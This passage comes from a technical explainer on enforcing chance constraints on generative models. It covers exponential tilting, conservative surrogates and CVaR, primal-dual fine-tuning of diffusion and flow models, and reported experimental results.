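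Zhou and colleagues also object that hard cutoffs are unstable, because a tiny change in the threshold can make the divergence between the old and new solutions infinite. A chance constraint has this problem only when ε = 0. When ε is positive, both solutions keep some probability on everything the base model can produce, and the divergence between them stays small as long as few outputs lie between the two thresholds. They also object that images kept by a cutoff often lie just past the threshold. This objection still applies when ε is positive, because an indicator tilt does nothing to discourage outputs that barely comply. If the classifier is noisy, some of those outputs will be real violations. A score tilt leaves more of a margin.

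Whether a score tilt reduces real violations depends on how well the score ranks them. In *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tilt a diffusion model toward failures to find rare faults in systems such as a truck with a trailer. Ideally they would sample only failures, but nobody knows in advance which scenarios fail, so they tilt by a learned score. They show that this makes failures more common only if failures tend to score higher than other scenarios. Likewise, tilting away from high toxicity scores makes toxic replies less common only if those replies tend to score higher than others.

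Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use a compromise for robot paths, a penalty that is zero for every path that obeys the rules and grows with the size of the breach, for example as its square. They prove that tilting by this penalty preserves the relative probabilities of compliant paths, and that as the tilt grows stronger, the violation probability never rises and approaches zero. The divergence from the pre-trained model exceeds that of the indicator tilt only by the term for changes inside V, which is multiplied by ε. At ε = 0.01, removing the worse half of the violations and moving their probability to the milder half would add 0.01 × log 2, or about 0.007 nats. An operator who cares how bad the remaining violations are can therefore make them milder with very little further change to the model.

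### Adding a reward

Operators often want the steered model to be better at something as well as safer. Gutjahr, De Santi and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Flow Optimization via Sequential Fine-Tuning for Molecular Design*, maximise

E[r(x)] − β · KL(q‖p0)

subject to a limit on an expected cost, where r is a reward, such as how strongly a molecule binds to its target, and β sets how much a departure from the base model counts. Using the indicator as the cost and ε as the limit turns this into a chance constraint. A constant reward gives back the problem of the least change.

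Without any limit, the optimum is another exponential tilt, p0(x)·e^(r(x)/β) after rescaling, as Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, set out. Call this reward-tuned distribution p_r. The limit adds a penalty of λ for each violation, so r − λ·1_V takes the place of r:

q(x) ∝ p0(x) · exp( (r(x) − λ·1_V(x)) / β ).

The objective equals a constant minus β·KL(q‖p_r), so this q is also the distribution closest to p_r that meets the limit. The earlier formula for λ still applies, with p_r(V) in place of p and a factor of β in front.

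When violations earn more reward than acceptable outputs, a larger λ is needed to meet the limit. For example, if p = 0.10, ε = 0.01 and β = 1, and every violation earns a fixed amount more than every acceptable output, the λ needed is 2.40 plus that amount.

| Extra reward for a violation | Violations with no limit | Violations if λ stays at 2.40 | λ that gives 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0% | 2.40 |
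| 1 | 23% | 2.7% | 3.40 |
| 5 | 94% | 60% | 7.40 |

Lowering β has the same effect as scaling up every reward, because p_r depends on r and β only through r/β. If violations have lower rewards than acceptable outputs, lowering β reduces the required λ, which reaches zero once p_r meets the limit on its own.

Gutjahr and colleagues warn against choosing a penalty weight by hand, because a fixed weight meets the limit only if it exceeds a problem-dependent threshold that is not known beforehand. Trial and error tends to produce a model that either breaks the limit or is needlessly conservative. A learned reward makes this worse, since optimisation can push the model toward invalid molecules that the reward scores too highly. Gutjahr and colleagues instead adjust the weight between rounds of fine-tuning.

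### What the formula requires

Tilting p0 can meet the limit only if the base model produces some acceptable outputs. If p = 1, every distribution q with finite KL(q‖p0) also produces only undesired outputs. If p = 0.9999, a tilt can meet a limit of 1 percent, but it makes each acceptable output 9,900 times as likely, and KL(q‖p0) is about 9 nats.

The tilt keeps the acceptable outputs in their original proportions, so a model can meet the limit and still give mostly unhelpful replies. Suppose a chatbot responds to a prompt with a harmful reply 90 percent of the time, a stock refusal 8 percent and a good answer 2 percent. At ε = 0.01, the closest compliant model refuses 79 percent of the time and gives the good answer 20 percent. An operator who wants more good answers has to add a reward for them.

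Reweighting results from measuring change with KL divergence. Moitra and colleagues compare KL divergence with Wasserstein distance, which measures how far outputs have to move. In their example, the base model's outputs form two clusters, around −2 and 2, and the reward is highest at 2. Under KL divergence, the best model makes the cluster around 2 more common. Under the Wasserstein distance they use, it moves every point halfway toward 2. If a Wasserstein distance were used with a chance constraint, the smallest change would come from repairing the violations nearest to compliance, leaving those that are hardest to repair. Such repairs are possible even when the base model never complies, though the repaired output may be something the base model would never have produced.

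A formula for q does not guarantee an efficient way to sample from it. Moitra and colleagues cite a proof that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can sample even approximately from the tilted distribution for some quite simple rewards. For the indicator alone, sampling is difficult only when acceptable outputs are rare, since otherwise screening works.

The derivation also allows any probability distribution, whereas fine-tuning can reach only those the network can represent. Smith and colleagues note that the ideal tilt may lie outside that class, though an expressive network should come close. For flow matching, Huan and colleagues show that if the trained model is within a total variation distance η of the ideal one, its violation probability is at most ε + η. They prove that η shrinks to zero as the network's velocity field approaches the ideal field.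 When the limit is strict, even a small η can matter. With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.02, the bound permits 3 percent violations, three times the limit.

In practice, a trained model can fall well short of the exact tilt. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) compares a molecule generator with the exact tilt toward a chemical property that it was trained to reproduce. At the moderate tilt strengths where the comparison was reliable, the generator achieved only 50 to 54 percent of the intended change in the property.

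## How can gradient descent enforce a limit on a yes-or-no event?

Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights to lower some number, such as an error, by computing how a small change in each weight would change that number. For a chance constraint, the number is the violation probability q(V), which is the mean of the violation indicator. Differentiating the indicator at each sampled output always gives zero, even when q(V) depends heavily on the weights.

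Suppose a model's score is a weight θ plus standard normal noise, and scores above 2 are violations. The violation rate is 2.3 percent at θ = 0 and 2.9 percent at θ = 0.1. But for almost any draw of the noise, a small enough change in θ leaves the score on the same side of the threshold, so the indicator (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise) has a derivative of zero. The change in the violation rate comes entirely from scores exactly at the threshold, which a finite sample almost never contains.

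An engineer can estimate the gradient of the probability without differentiating the indicator, or replace the indicator with a function that has a useful slope.

### Estimating the gradient from samples

Because the gradient of q equals q times the gradient of log q,

∇q(V) = E[ 1_V(x) · ∇ log q(x) ], with x drawn from q.

To use this formula, an engineer samples outputs, marks the violations, and adjusts the weights to make the violating outputs less likely. Reinforcement learning researchers call this method policy gradient. Statisticians call it the score-function method, but their "score" is ∇ log q(x) and is unrelated to c(x).

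A policy gradient needs only a yes-or-no verdict on each output, so the criterion can be a human judgement or the result of a simulation. It also works for text, where derivatives can't pass through the random choice of a token. For diffusion models, Liang and Yu describe DDPO, which treats denoising as a series of decisions and applies policy gradients, and DRaFT, which differentiates the reward through the sampling steps. DDPO can use a yes-or-no indicator as the reward, but in DRaFT the indicator's gradient would be zero.

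The drawback of policy gradients is that their signal gets noisier as training makes violations rarer. At a violation rate of 10 percent, a batch of 64 outputs contains about six violations. When the rate is 1 percent, 53 percent of such batches contain none, and the formula returns zero. Just measuring a 1 percent rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 9,900 samples, and a 0.1 percent rate takes about ten times as many.

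### Conservative surrogates

Let z = c(x) − τ, so an output is a violation when z > 0. A surrogate φ(z) is conservative if it never lies below the violation indicator. Its mean is then at least q(V), so a model with E[φ(z)] ≤ ε also satisfies q(V) ≤ ε. Researchers in optimisation have studied such surrogates for decades, and Nemirovski (2012) calls them "safe" in *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints*.

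Two common choices are

- the ramp, max(1 + βz, 0)
- the exponential, exp(βz)

where β is a positive number that sets the steepness (not the KL weight of the previous section). Both equal 1 at the threshold and keep rising above it. The ramp reaches zero at a distance 1/β below the threshold, while the exponential never does. Since 1 + y is never more than e^y, the ramp never exceeds the exponential with the same β.

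The slope of the surrogate determines how much each output contributes to the gradient. The ramp has slope β for violations and for outputs within 1/β of violating, and slope zero for safer outputs. The exponential gives every output some weight, and gives worse outputs more. Entesari and Fazlyab derive both surrogates for language models and use the ramp in their experiments.

After replacing the indicator with the surrogate, an engineer can use the same training loop as for an average constraint, with ε as the limit on the surrogate's mean. For sampled text, the surrogate can replace the indicator in the policy gradient. Near misses then also contribute to the gradient, so fewer batches are uninformative.

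However, the surrogate overstates the violation rate. Suppose 98 of 100 outputs have z = −0.2 and two have z = +0.3.

| Measure | At β = 10 | At the best β |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 2% | 2% |
| Mean of the ramp | 8% | 5% (β = 5) |
| Mean of the exponential | 53% | 40% (β ≈ 7) |

At β = 10, the ramp is zero for each of the 98 acceptable outputs and 4 for each violation, which gives a mean of 8 percent. A gentler ramp gives the violations smaller values, but below β = 5 it is also positive for the acceptable outputs. The exponential at β = 10 is about 0.14 for each acceptable output and 20 for each violation, so the acceptable outputs alone contribute 13 percentage points to the mean.

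Engineers sometimes instead use the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−βz)), a smoothed step from 0 to 1. It isn't conservative, because it equals one half at the threshold and stays below 1 for every violation. Suppose 10 percent of outputs exceed the threshold by 0.02 and the rest are 1 below it. At β = 10, the sigmoid's mean is 5.5 percent, so the model would pass a 6 percent limit despite a true violation rate of 10 percent. Since the sigmoid is at least one half on violations, keeping its mean at or below ε guarantees only that the violation probability is below 2ε.

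### The best ramp gives a CVaR condition

A chance constraint doesn't specify β, so an operator may accept a model if the ramp's mean is at most ε for any positive β. Dividing the condition E[max(1 + βz, 0)] ≤ ε by βε and writing η for −1/β gives

η + E[max(z − η, 0)] / ε ≤ 0.

Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that the smallest value of the left-hand side over all η is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of z, which is the mean of z over the worst fraction ε of outputs. The best ramp therefore replaces "at most a fraction ε of outputs may exceed the threshold" with "the worst fraction ε of outputs must not exceed the threshold on average". In the example, the worst five outputs are two at +0.3 and three at −0.2, which average zero, so the best ramp gives 5 percent.

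For any convex, conservative surrogate that rises with z, some ramp is at least as tight. The surrogate is at least 1 at the threshold, so it lies on or above a straight line that passes through 1 there. It is also never negative, so it lies on or above the ramp with the same slope as that line. Nemirovski and Shapiro use a general class of convex conservative approximations because chance-constrained problems can be intractable and convex ones are much easier to solve.

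The exponential leads to a different condition. Taking logarithms of E[exp(βz)] ≤ ε and dividing by β gives

(1/β) log E[exp(βz)] ≤ (1/β) log ε.

The left-hand side is the entropic risk of z, as Entesari and Fazlyab point out. It is close to the mean when β is small and approaches the worst value of z as β grows. The right-hand side is negative, so the entropic risk must be below zero by at least log(1/ε)/β, which is 0.3 at ε = 0.05 and β = 10. A model whose outputs all have z = −0.2 fails this condition, although it never produces a violation.

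### What conservatism costs

A stricter condition requires a larger change to the base model. Suppose 10 percent of the base model's outputs have z = +0.3, 90 percent have z = −0.2, and the limit is ε = 0.05. Steering can change only the proportions between these two values, so the formula for the exact solution's KL divergence gives the minimum in each case.

| Condition | Highest violation rate that satisfies it | Least change, in nats |
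|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint | 5% | 0.017 |
| Ramp, best β (CVaR) | 2% | 0.051 |
| Ramp, β = 10 | 1.25% | 0.066 |
| Exponential, best β | 0.01% | 0.105 |
| Exponential, β = 10 | Even 0% fails | Impossible |

The CVaR condition triples the change. The exponential with the best β comes close to a hard constraint, since removing every violation would also take about 0.105 nats.

Surrogates overestimate the probability of an undesired output much less when acceptable outputs are well clear of the threshold. If the 98 acceptable outputs in the earlier example were at z = −2 instead of −0.2, the best ramp would give 2.3 percent and the best exponential 4.9 percent, against the true 2 percent. The overestimate is largest when many outputs only just comply. A chance constraint does not discourage such outputs, so its exact solution may include many of them, and a surrogate can rule that solution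 out.

A non-convex function can follow the indicator more closely, but the closer it gets, the more it shares the indicator's lack of a gradient. A ramp capped at 1 is still conservative, and in the example it gives exactly 2 percent for any β of 5 or more. But the cap makes it flat above the threshold, so only near misses have a gradient, and the two violations have none. A doubled sigmoid is also conservative. A very steep one gives 4 percent in the example, but its slope is almost zero at both −0.2 and +0.3.

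*Sequential Convex Approximations to Joint Chance Constrained Programs* (Hong, Yang and Zhang, 2011) solves a sequence of convex problems instead of using one approximation. The capped ramp, for example, equals one ramp minus another, max(1 + βz, 0) − max(βz, 0). Replacing the subtracted ramp with a straight line that touches it at the current solution gives a convex problem that is still conservative. Solving that problem gives a new solution, where the step is repeated. With a neural network, even the individual problems aren't convex, so this method doesn't guarantee finding the best model.

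A simpler approach is to train with a surrogate but measure the true violation rate on fresh samples. If the limit is 5 percent and the trained model's rate is 2 percent, the operator can loosen the surrogate's limit and train again. The conservative guarantee no longer applies after this change, and the model must pass a separate test.

### Frequency and severity

Convex surrogates keep increasing as z rises above the threshold, so they penalise severe violations more than mild ones, whether or not the operator wants this. For example, suppose two models have z = −0.2 on all acceptable outputs, but model A exceeds the threshold by 0.3 on 2 percent of outputs and model B exceeds it by 10 on 0.1 percent. Model A violates a chance constraint with ε = 0.01, and model B satisfies it. CVaR, the mean of z over the worst 1 percent of outputs, is 0.3 for A and 0.82 for B, so it ranks B as worse.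 The best ramp gives both models nearly the same violation rate, 5 percent for A and 5.1 percent for B, although B's true rate is a twentieth of A's.

If z measures harm, such as the speed of a collision or the cost of a repair, the operator may well prefer A, and CVaR is then a reasonable aim in itself. Like a chance constraint, it focuses on bad outputs, but it also accounts for how bad they are. Very good outputs can't offset the bad ones because CVaR averages only the worst fraction of outputs.

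CVaR is less suitable when the size of the score has no clear meaning. If a toxicity classifier gives one reply 0.99 and another 0.85, the difference may reflect its confidence rather than how much harm each reply would do. Converting the scores to log-odds can change which of two models has the lower CVaR, but it leaves the violation probability unchanged if the threshold is converted too. A chance constraint needs only a threshold that separates acceptable from unacceptable outputs.

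### Fine-tuning for the worst outputs

Wang, De Santi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tune diffusion and flow models to raise the mean reward of their worst outputs. They maximise

CVaR_f[r] − α · KL(q‖p0),

where CVaR_f[r] is the mean reward over the lowest fraction f of outputs and α is the weight on staying close to the base model.

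Standard fine-tuning methods maximise a mean reward over all outputs, and CVaR isn't one, since the cutoff for the worst outputs moves as the model changes. An earlier method, Flow Density Control, handles this by fine-tuning several times and updating the cutoff after each run. Wang and colleagues avoid the repetition by writing CVaR as a maximum over cutoffs t:

CVaR_f[r] = max over t of { t − E[max(t − r, 0)] / f }.

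For a fixed t, what remains is an ordinary reward problem with the reward −max(t − r, 0)/f, and its solution is an exponential tilt of the base model. Substituting that solution leaves a function of t alone,

F(t) = t + α log E[ exp( −max(t − r, 0) / (αf) ) ], with x drawn from p0.

Because the expectation involves only the base model, an engineer can draw and score one batch of base samples, find the t that maximises F, and fine-tune once with the corresponding reward. Outputs above the cutoff receive no penalty, and those below it receive one proportional to the shortfall.

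At the optimum, exactly a fraction f of outputs have a reward below t. The operator chooses f and the method determines t, whereas in a chance constraint the operator chooses both. To enforce a particular limit this way, the operator would have to set f = ε and lower α until t reached the lowest acceptable reward.

The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that their distribution under the base model is continuous, and that the distributions the network can represent form a convex set. Wang and colleagues also claim that F is strictly concave, so that any peak a search finds is the highest. Liang and Yu study the same function with the sign reversed and show that the claim fails in general. Differentiating F twice gives

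F″(t) = P(1 − P)/(αf²) − h/f,

where P is the share of outputs below t and h is the density of rewards at t, both under the tilted distribution. F is concave only where h is large enough, and it curves the wrong way wherever rewards have a gap.

Gaps are likely when outputs either clearly succeed or clearly fail. Suppose 30 percent of outputs have a reward close to 0 and the rest a reward close to 1, with f = 0.2 and α = 1. F then has two peaks, one of about 0 near t = 0 and one of about 0.65 near t = 1. A search that climbs from below stops at the peak near t = 0, where the penalties are so small that fine-tuning would leave the model almost unchanged. Evaluating F at many points across the whole range avoids this error, and it takes little compute because F has only one variable.

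The table gives results from two tests with f = 0.2. In the first, the base model is a two-dimensional normal distribution, the reward is the sum of the coordinates, and Wang and colleagues compute the ideal distributions directly. In the second, they fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 82 GPU hours for each method. The reward comes from ImageReward, a model trained on human preferences.

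| Test | Method | Mean reward | Mean of the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | Base model | 0.00 | −1.98 |
| Normal distribution | Expected reward | 2.03 | 0.03 |
| Normal distribution | CVaR | 2.00 | 1.23 |
| Images | Base model | 0.271 | −1.147 |
| Images | Expected reward | 0.852 | −0.370 |
| Images | Flow Density Control | 0.633 | −0.604 |
| Images | CVaR | 0.850 | −0.306 |

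In the first test, the means are almost equal but the tails are very different. If a negative reward counts as a violation, the ideal distribution for expected reward has a violation probability of 7.9 percent, and the one for CVaR has about 0.02 percent. The CVaR solution is also further from the base model, at 1.4 nats against 1.0, but this explains only a small part of the gap, because tuning for expected reward would still leave 4.5 percent violations at 1.4 nats. An indicator tilt could reach 0.02 percent at 0.69 nats, so for an operator who cares only whether the reward is negative, the CVaR solution moves twice as far from the base model as necessary.

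The gain on images is much smaller. Tuning for expected reward already raises the mean of the worst 20 percent by 0.78, and CVaR adds another 0.06, each with a reported uncertainty of about 0.03. The images also become slightly less varied, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the loss of varied but poor images.

They also use the method in the opposite direction, to find exceptionally stable molecules by raising the mean of the best 10 percent. Few outputs were above the cutoff at first, which made the training signal sparse, so they began with the mean over all molecules and gradually narrowed the fraction. Training against a rare violation has the same problem, because a ramp that is flat for safe outputs gives no gradient on a batch that contains only safe outputs.

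### Steering away from the worst outputs without retraining

Liang and Yu change only how a diffusion model samples. They minimise a weighted combination of mean cost and CVaR, plus a KL penalty. At each denoising step, their main sampler draws several candidates, estimates the final cost each would lead to, and picks one at random, with lower-cost candidates more likely to be picked. As in fine-tuning, the problem reduces to finding a single cutoff.

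The function to minimise may have several low points, so they add a quadratic term (κ/2)(η − η_c)², where η is the cutoff and η_c is a chosen centre. If κ is large enough, only one low point remains, and they can find it with ternary search. This method compares the function's values at two points that divide an interval into thirds, discards the outer third next to the higher value, and repeats.

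Their guarantee bounds the total variation distance between the sampler's outputs and the ideal distribution. The bound has one term for error in the cutoff and another for error in the cost estimates. The guarantee assumes that costs are bounded, that a linear model can represent the quantity behind the estimates exactly, and that the sampler has an unlimited number of candidates at each step.

The guarantee is of little use for the synthetic experiment, in which costs run from 0 to 50 and CVaR covers the worst 20 percent. The bound multiplies the error in the cost estimates by e^250, or about 10^108, so it would be informative only if the estimates were almost perfect. The sampler uses ten candidates per step and a neural network for the estimates. The general condition for a single low point requires κ above 6.25, but the experiment uses 0.02. The reported results hardly changed for κ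 between 0 and 0.2, which suggests that the search worked well in that range even though the condition was not met.

The base model in that experiment is a mixture of heavy-tailed distributions. Liang and Yu drew 1,000 outputs in each of ten runs and counted how many had a cost-function value above the base model's 80th percentile.

| Sampler | Mean cost | Mean of the worst 20% | Outputs above the base model's 80th percentile |
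|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.37 | 8.38 | 19.4% |
| Steered by expected cost | 0.71 | 1.34 | 1.95% |
| Steered by CVaR | 0.59 | 1.02 | None in 10,000 |

Steering by CVaR also gives the lower mean cost, which is odd because the other sampler targets the mean. Both use the same KL weight, but the CVaR penalty is five times as steep above the cutoff, so the CVaR sampler probably moves further from the base model. Stronger steering is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because CVaR left fewer high-cost outputs at all four KL weights Liang and Yu tested. It also gave a better trade-off between avoiding high costs and keeping outputs likely under the base model.

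On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the benefit of steering by CVaR instead of expected cost depended on the reward. For images of a cat, this change raised the mean compressibility reward of the worst 20 percent from −89.7 to −78.4, compared with −123.4 without steering. For an aesthetic score, it raised the mean of the worst 20 percent only from 5.515 to 5.534, compared with 5.460 without steering.

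## How are diffusion and flow models fine-tuned to a chosen violation rate?

Engineers can reach a chosen violation rate by adjusting the penalty weight λ while the model trains. This is called a primal-dual loop, and each round has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of outputs from the current model and measure v, the share that are violations.
2. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(v − ε)), where the step size η sets how fast λ moves.
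3. Train the model for a while to lower KL(q‖p0) + λ·q(V).

The penalty grows while the violation rate is above ε and shrinks while it is below. It settles at the value that makes the rate equal ε, or at zero if the base model already meets this limit. An operator who also wants a higher reward subtracts the expected reward from the quantity in step 3.

For a fixed λ, step 3 would ideally produce the exponential tilt derived earlier, and an engineer can estimate the right λ for that tilt from base samples alone. The loop is still useful because a trained network seldom matches the ideal tilt. The loop measures the network's actual violation rate, so it can correct for the difference.

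No published method appears to apply this loop to the violation rate of a pre-trained diffusion or flow model, but several come close. Gutjahr and colleagues fine-tune pre-trained models under the expected-cost limit described earlier. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) uses the same update for λ to hold the KL divergence from the base model at a set level. *Chance-constrained Flow Matching for High-Fidelity Constraint-aware Generation* (2025) changes only the sampling, despite its name. Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tune language models rather than diffusion or flow models. The most relevant experiments are by Smith and colleagues, who fine-tune pre-trained models to generate a class with an exact probability, and Huan and colleagues, who impose a chance constraint while training on data.

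### Overshoot and noisy estimates

Suppose the base model's violation rate is 10 percent, the limit is 1 percent, and step 3 always finds the best model for the current λ. Then λ has to reach 2.40. With η = 10, λ rises to 0.9 in the first round, and the violation rate takes about 20 rounds to fall to 1.1 percent. With η = 100, λ jumps to 9 in the first round and takes eight more rounds to fall to about 2.4. While λ is above 2.40, steering changes the model more than the limit requires.

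λ falls slowly because the violation rate v cannot be negative. At a limit of ε = 0.01, v − ε is never below −0.01, so with a step size of η = 100, each round lowers λ by at most 1. A stricter limit makes λ fall even more slowly.

In practice, the model takes only a limited number of gradient steps between updates to λ, so it lags behind. As a result, λ keeps rising until the violation rate reaches ε, and by then it is too high. The rate continues to fall, λ eventually drops too far, and the rate rises above ε again. Hadou and colleagues describe a related problem in which a diffusion model trained while λ changes reflects the history of λ instead of its current value.

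Noise in v adds to the swings. When the true rate is exactly 1 percent, 37 percent of batches of 100 outputs contain no violation, and 26 percent contain two or more. Averaging over recent batches reduces this noise. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) does this when fine-tuning a vision-language model, though it limits the mean of a scorer's probabilities instead of the mean of yes-or-no verdicts. If each new batch gets a weight of 0.3 in the running average, the standard error falls to 42 percent of a single batch's. But the average lags by about two rounds, which can make the swings worse.

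Two other remedies act on the penalty directly:

- A proportional-integral rule comes from control engineering. The ordinary λ is a running sum of past gaps, which makes it slow to change direction. The rule adds a term proportional to the current gap, so the penalty eases as soon as the rate starts to fall. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) builds its method for chance constraints on this idea.
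- An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty on the squared gap to the usual λ term. This extra penalty fades as the rate approaches the limit. *Constrained Molecular Generation via Sequential Flow Model Fine-Tuning* uses an augmented Lagrangian to fine-tune molecule generators.

### From a final verdict to every denoising step

The criterion judges only the finished output, but a diffusion model builds that output over many steps, and training has to change those steps. In the standard sampler, each step draws the next state from a normal distribution whose mean comes from the network. Every step therefore has a probability that the engineer can compute, and the log-probability of a whole path is a sum over its steps. The policy gradient from the previous section becomes

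∇q(V) = E[ 1_V(x_0) · Σ_t ∇ log q(x_{t−1} | x_t) ],

where x_T is the starting noise and x_0 is the finished output. *SHIFT* (2026), on video models, gives the same formula for a general reward. Lowering q(V) this way makes every step on a path that ended in a violation less likely.

Some sampling steps contribute more to a violation than others. Diffusion and flow models settle the outline of an image before its details, and *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) makes use of this. The early steps probably decide whether a picture shows a weapon, while later ones decide its texture. Let h(x_t) be the probability that a path at x_t will end in a violation. A step that raises h from 0.02 to 0.40 contributes most to the risk of a violation, whatever happens afterwards.

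The ideal steered model multiplies the base probability of each possible next state by 1 − (1 − e^(−λ))·h, where h is this probability, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With λ = 2.40, a next state with h = 0.40 keeps 64 percent of its weight before rescaling, and one with h = 0.02 keeps 98 percent. Nobody knows h in advance, so an engineer has to estimate it or use the noisier formula above.

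Flow models need a modified sampler, because the usual one follows a deterministic path whose steps have no probabilities. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) explains how Flow-GRPO, a method from 2025, replaces this path with a random one that has the same distribution of states at every moment, so that each step has a normal distribution. Flow-GRPO raised a text-to-image model's accuracy on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, from 63 to 95 percent. The method maximises a reward, so the 95 percent was not a target set in advance.

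*Weighted Adjoint Matching* instead assumes a reward with a gradient, so a yes-or-no criterion would first need a surrogate.

The states used in training also affect the result. According to *Integration Matters* (2026), earlier fine-tuning methods often apply the constraint to examples with noise added, which can differ from the states a model passes through during generation. *Integration Matters* instead measures violations on finished samples and trains the model along the paths that led to them. This is a more direct way to train for a chance constraint, which limits the violation rate of generated outputs.

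### Why the starting noise matters

Fine-tuning changes the denoising steps but usually not the distribution of the starting noise. Suppose 10 percent of starting points lead to a violation 90 percent of the time, and the rest do so about 1 percent of the time, for an overall rate of 10 percent. With λ = 2.40, training at best divides the odds of a violation by 11 at each starting point. The bad starting points still lead to violations 45 percent of the time, and the overall rate is 4.6 percent instead of 1 percent. A primal-dual loop would respond by raising λ further, but the model would then be further from the base model than necessary.

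*Adjoint Matching* (Domingo i Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues) proves that fine-tuning needs a specific "memoryless" noise schedule to account for this dependence. The schedule adds so much noise along the way that the finished output no longer depends on the starting point. The 2026 survey describes the alternative of also learning a new distribution for the starting noise.

The measured KL divergence can also be misleading, because engineers usually add it up over the denoising steps, and this total is at least as large as the divergence between the finished outputs. Passaro and colleagues show that the ideal fine-tuned model would retrace the same paths as the base model if noise were added back to its outputs. The two divergences are therefore equal for the ideal model and can differ only for models that fall short of it.

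### Fine-tuning to an exact share

Smith and colleagues propose two objectives for bringing the mean of a statistic h, such as the violation indicator, to a chosen value h*. The relax loss is

(E[h(x)] − h*)² + w · KL(q‖p0),

where w is a small weight. (Smith and colleagues call it λ, but it multiplies the KL term, not the constraint.) The reward loss begins by estimating the multiplier of the ideal tilt from base samples, then fine-tunes the model toward that tilt. For a violation rate, this means ordinary fine-tuning with a fixed penalty for each violation.

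Computing either objective requires only samples, their probabilities under the model, and the value of h for each sample, so h can be a yes-or-no verdict. For a diffusion model, the probability used is that of the whole denoising path.

Minimizing the relax loss always leaves the violation rate slightly above the target, because at the target the squared term has zero gradient while the KL term still pulls toward the base model. With a base rate of 10 percent and a target of 1 percent, the model that minimizes the loss has a violation rate of 1.9 percent when the KL weight w is 0.01 and 1.1 percent when w is 0.001. An augmented Lagrangian removes this error by combining the squared term with an adjustable multiplier λ.

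Smith and colleagues tested rare events on a diffusion model whose outputs form two clusters on a line. They tried to halve the probability of one cluster, using batches of 100 outputs. When that cluster started at 1 percent, both objectives removed about 80 to 90 percent of the error. At 0.1 percent they removed about half, which is respectable because about nine in ten batches contain no output from the cluster. They did worse on rarer clusters.

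Fine-tuning also worked in the opposite direction, raising a cluster's share of samples from as little as 0.1 percent to 80 percent with high accuracy. This is probably because the cluster becomes more common as fine-tuning progresses, so each batch contains more information than the last. When the goal is to reduce violations, they become rarer and each batch contains less information.

The larger tests used models of proteins, images and text. The table gives results for the relax loss.

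| Model | Target | Error after fine-tuning | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie2, a diffusion model with 15 million parameters | Mix of protein structures found in nature | Cut nearly fivefold | More unusable designs |
| ESM3-open, a masked language model with 1.4 billion | The same mix | Cut about twofold | Slightly more unusable designs |
| TarFlow, a normalizing flow with 463 million | Equal shares of six wild animals | 0.101, down from 0.306 | Less realistic images |
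| Gemma-2-9B-IT, a language model with 9 billion | Equal numbers of male and female characters in each profession | Less than a third of what an earlier method left | Further from the base model than the earlier method |

The error for TarFlow is a total variation distance, which here is the share of images that would have to show a different animal for all six animals to appear equally often. It fell from about 31 percent to 10 percent, but the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, rose from 15.9 to 21.0. About 8 percent of the images generated after fine-tuning showed animals outside the wildlife class, and others blended several animals. The constraint applied only to the balance of species, so it was mainly the KL term that discouraged malformed images.

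Fine-tuning worked much better than making the protein models more random. Both methods made Genie2's structures more varied, but 74 percent of the designs were unusable with added sampling noise, compared with 14 percent after fine-tuning.

The reward loss was less reliable. On the protein task it had to use 15 targets instead of 99, because 2,500 samples were too few to estimate the multipliers for more targets. On the image task it left the model close to the base model and did not reduce the error. Smith and colleagues still recommend trying it first when computing time is limited, because it avoids a search for w.

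The language model's gender balance improved for four of six professions that were absent from fine-tuning and became worse for the other two. A violation rate tuned on one set of prompts could similarly fall on some new prompts and rise on others.

### An exact share is not a cap

If a model violates the criterion 0.3 percent of the time and the limit is 1 percent, a chance constraint requires no change, whereas fine-tuning to a rate of exactly 1 percent would more than triple the violations. The multiplier λ can take either sign when the target is exact, but under a chance constraint, the max(0, ·) in step 2 of the primal-dual loop prevents it from becoming negative and rewarding violations.

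The problem is most likely to arise when there are many prompts. Suppose a chatbot fabricates 5 percent of its answers on one topic and none on another. An exact target of 1 percent for each topic would penalise good answers on the second topic, where the model already does better than required.

The relax loss can be changed to penalise only rates above the limit, using max(q(V) − ε, 0)², but noisy estimates then bias training towards a rate below the limit. For a model exactly at a 1 percent limit, about a quarter of batches of 100 contain at least two violations and incur a penalty, and the other batches do nothing to offset it. The update for λ in the primal-dual loop mostly avoids this bias, because batches with no violations lower λ.

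### Training with a required satisfaction rate

Huan and colleagues do cap the violation rate. They require the share of acceptable outputs to be at least b, so the limit on violations is ε = 1 − b. Their method, Primal-Dual Flow Matching, trains a flow model on a data set instead of adjusting a pre-trained one. It uses the ordinary flow-matching loss, which keeps the model close to the training data rather than to p0, as step 3 of the loop above does.

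The indicator has no useful gradient, so a second network provides a smooth substitute. This network is trained on paths generated by the current model, each labeled by whether its final output is acceptable, and learns to predict that label from any point along the path. Its prediction estimates 1 − h, the chance of ending in an acceptable output. The gradient of this estimate gives the direction in which a small change makes an acceptable output more likely. Training then adjusts the velocity field in that direction, more strongly when λ is larger.

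The method trains an ordinary flow model and then the predictor. After that, it repeatedly updates λ, retrains the flow and retrains the predictor. The criterion can be any program that returns yes or no.

Huan and colleagues prove that the earlier bound on violations also holds for this loop in the long run, with extra error if training stops short of the best model for each λ. The proof assumes that λ stays bounded and that the engineer measures the violation rate exactly at every update. If the measurements are noisy but unbiased, the guarantee holds only on average. The step sizes must also shrink, slowly enough for λ to reach its optimum but fast enough for the fluctuations to disappear.

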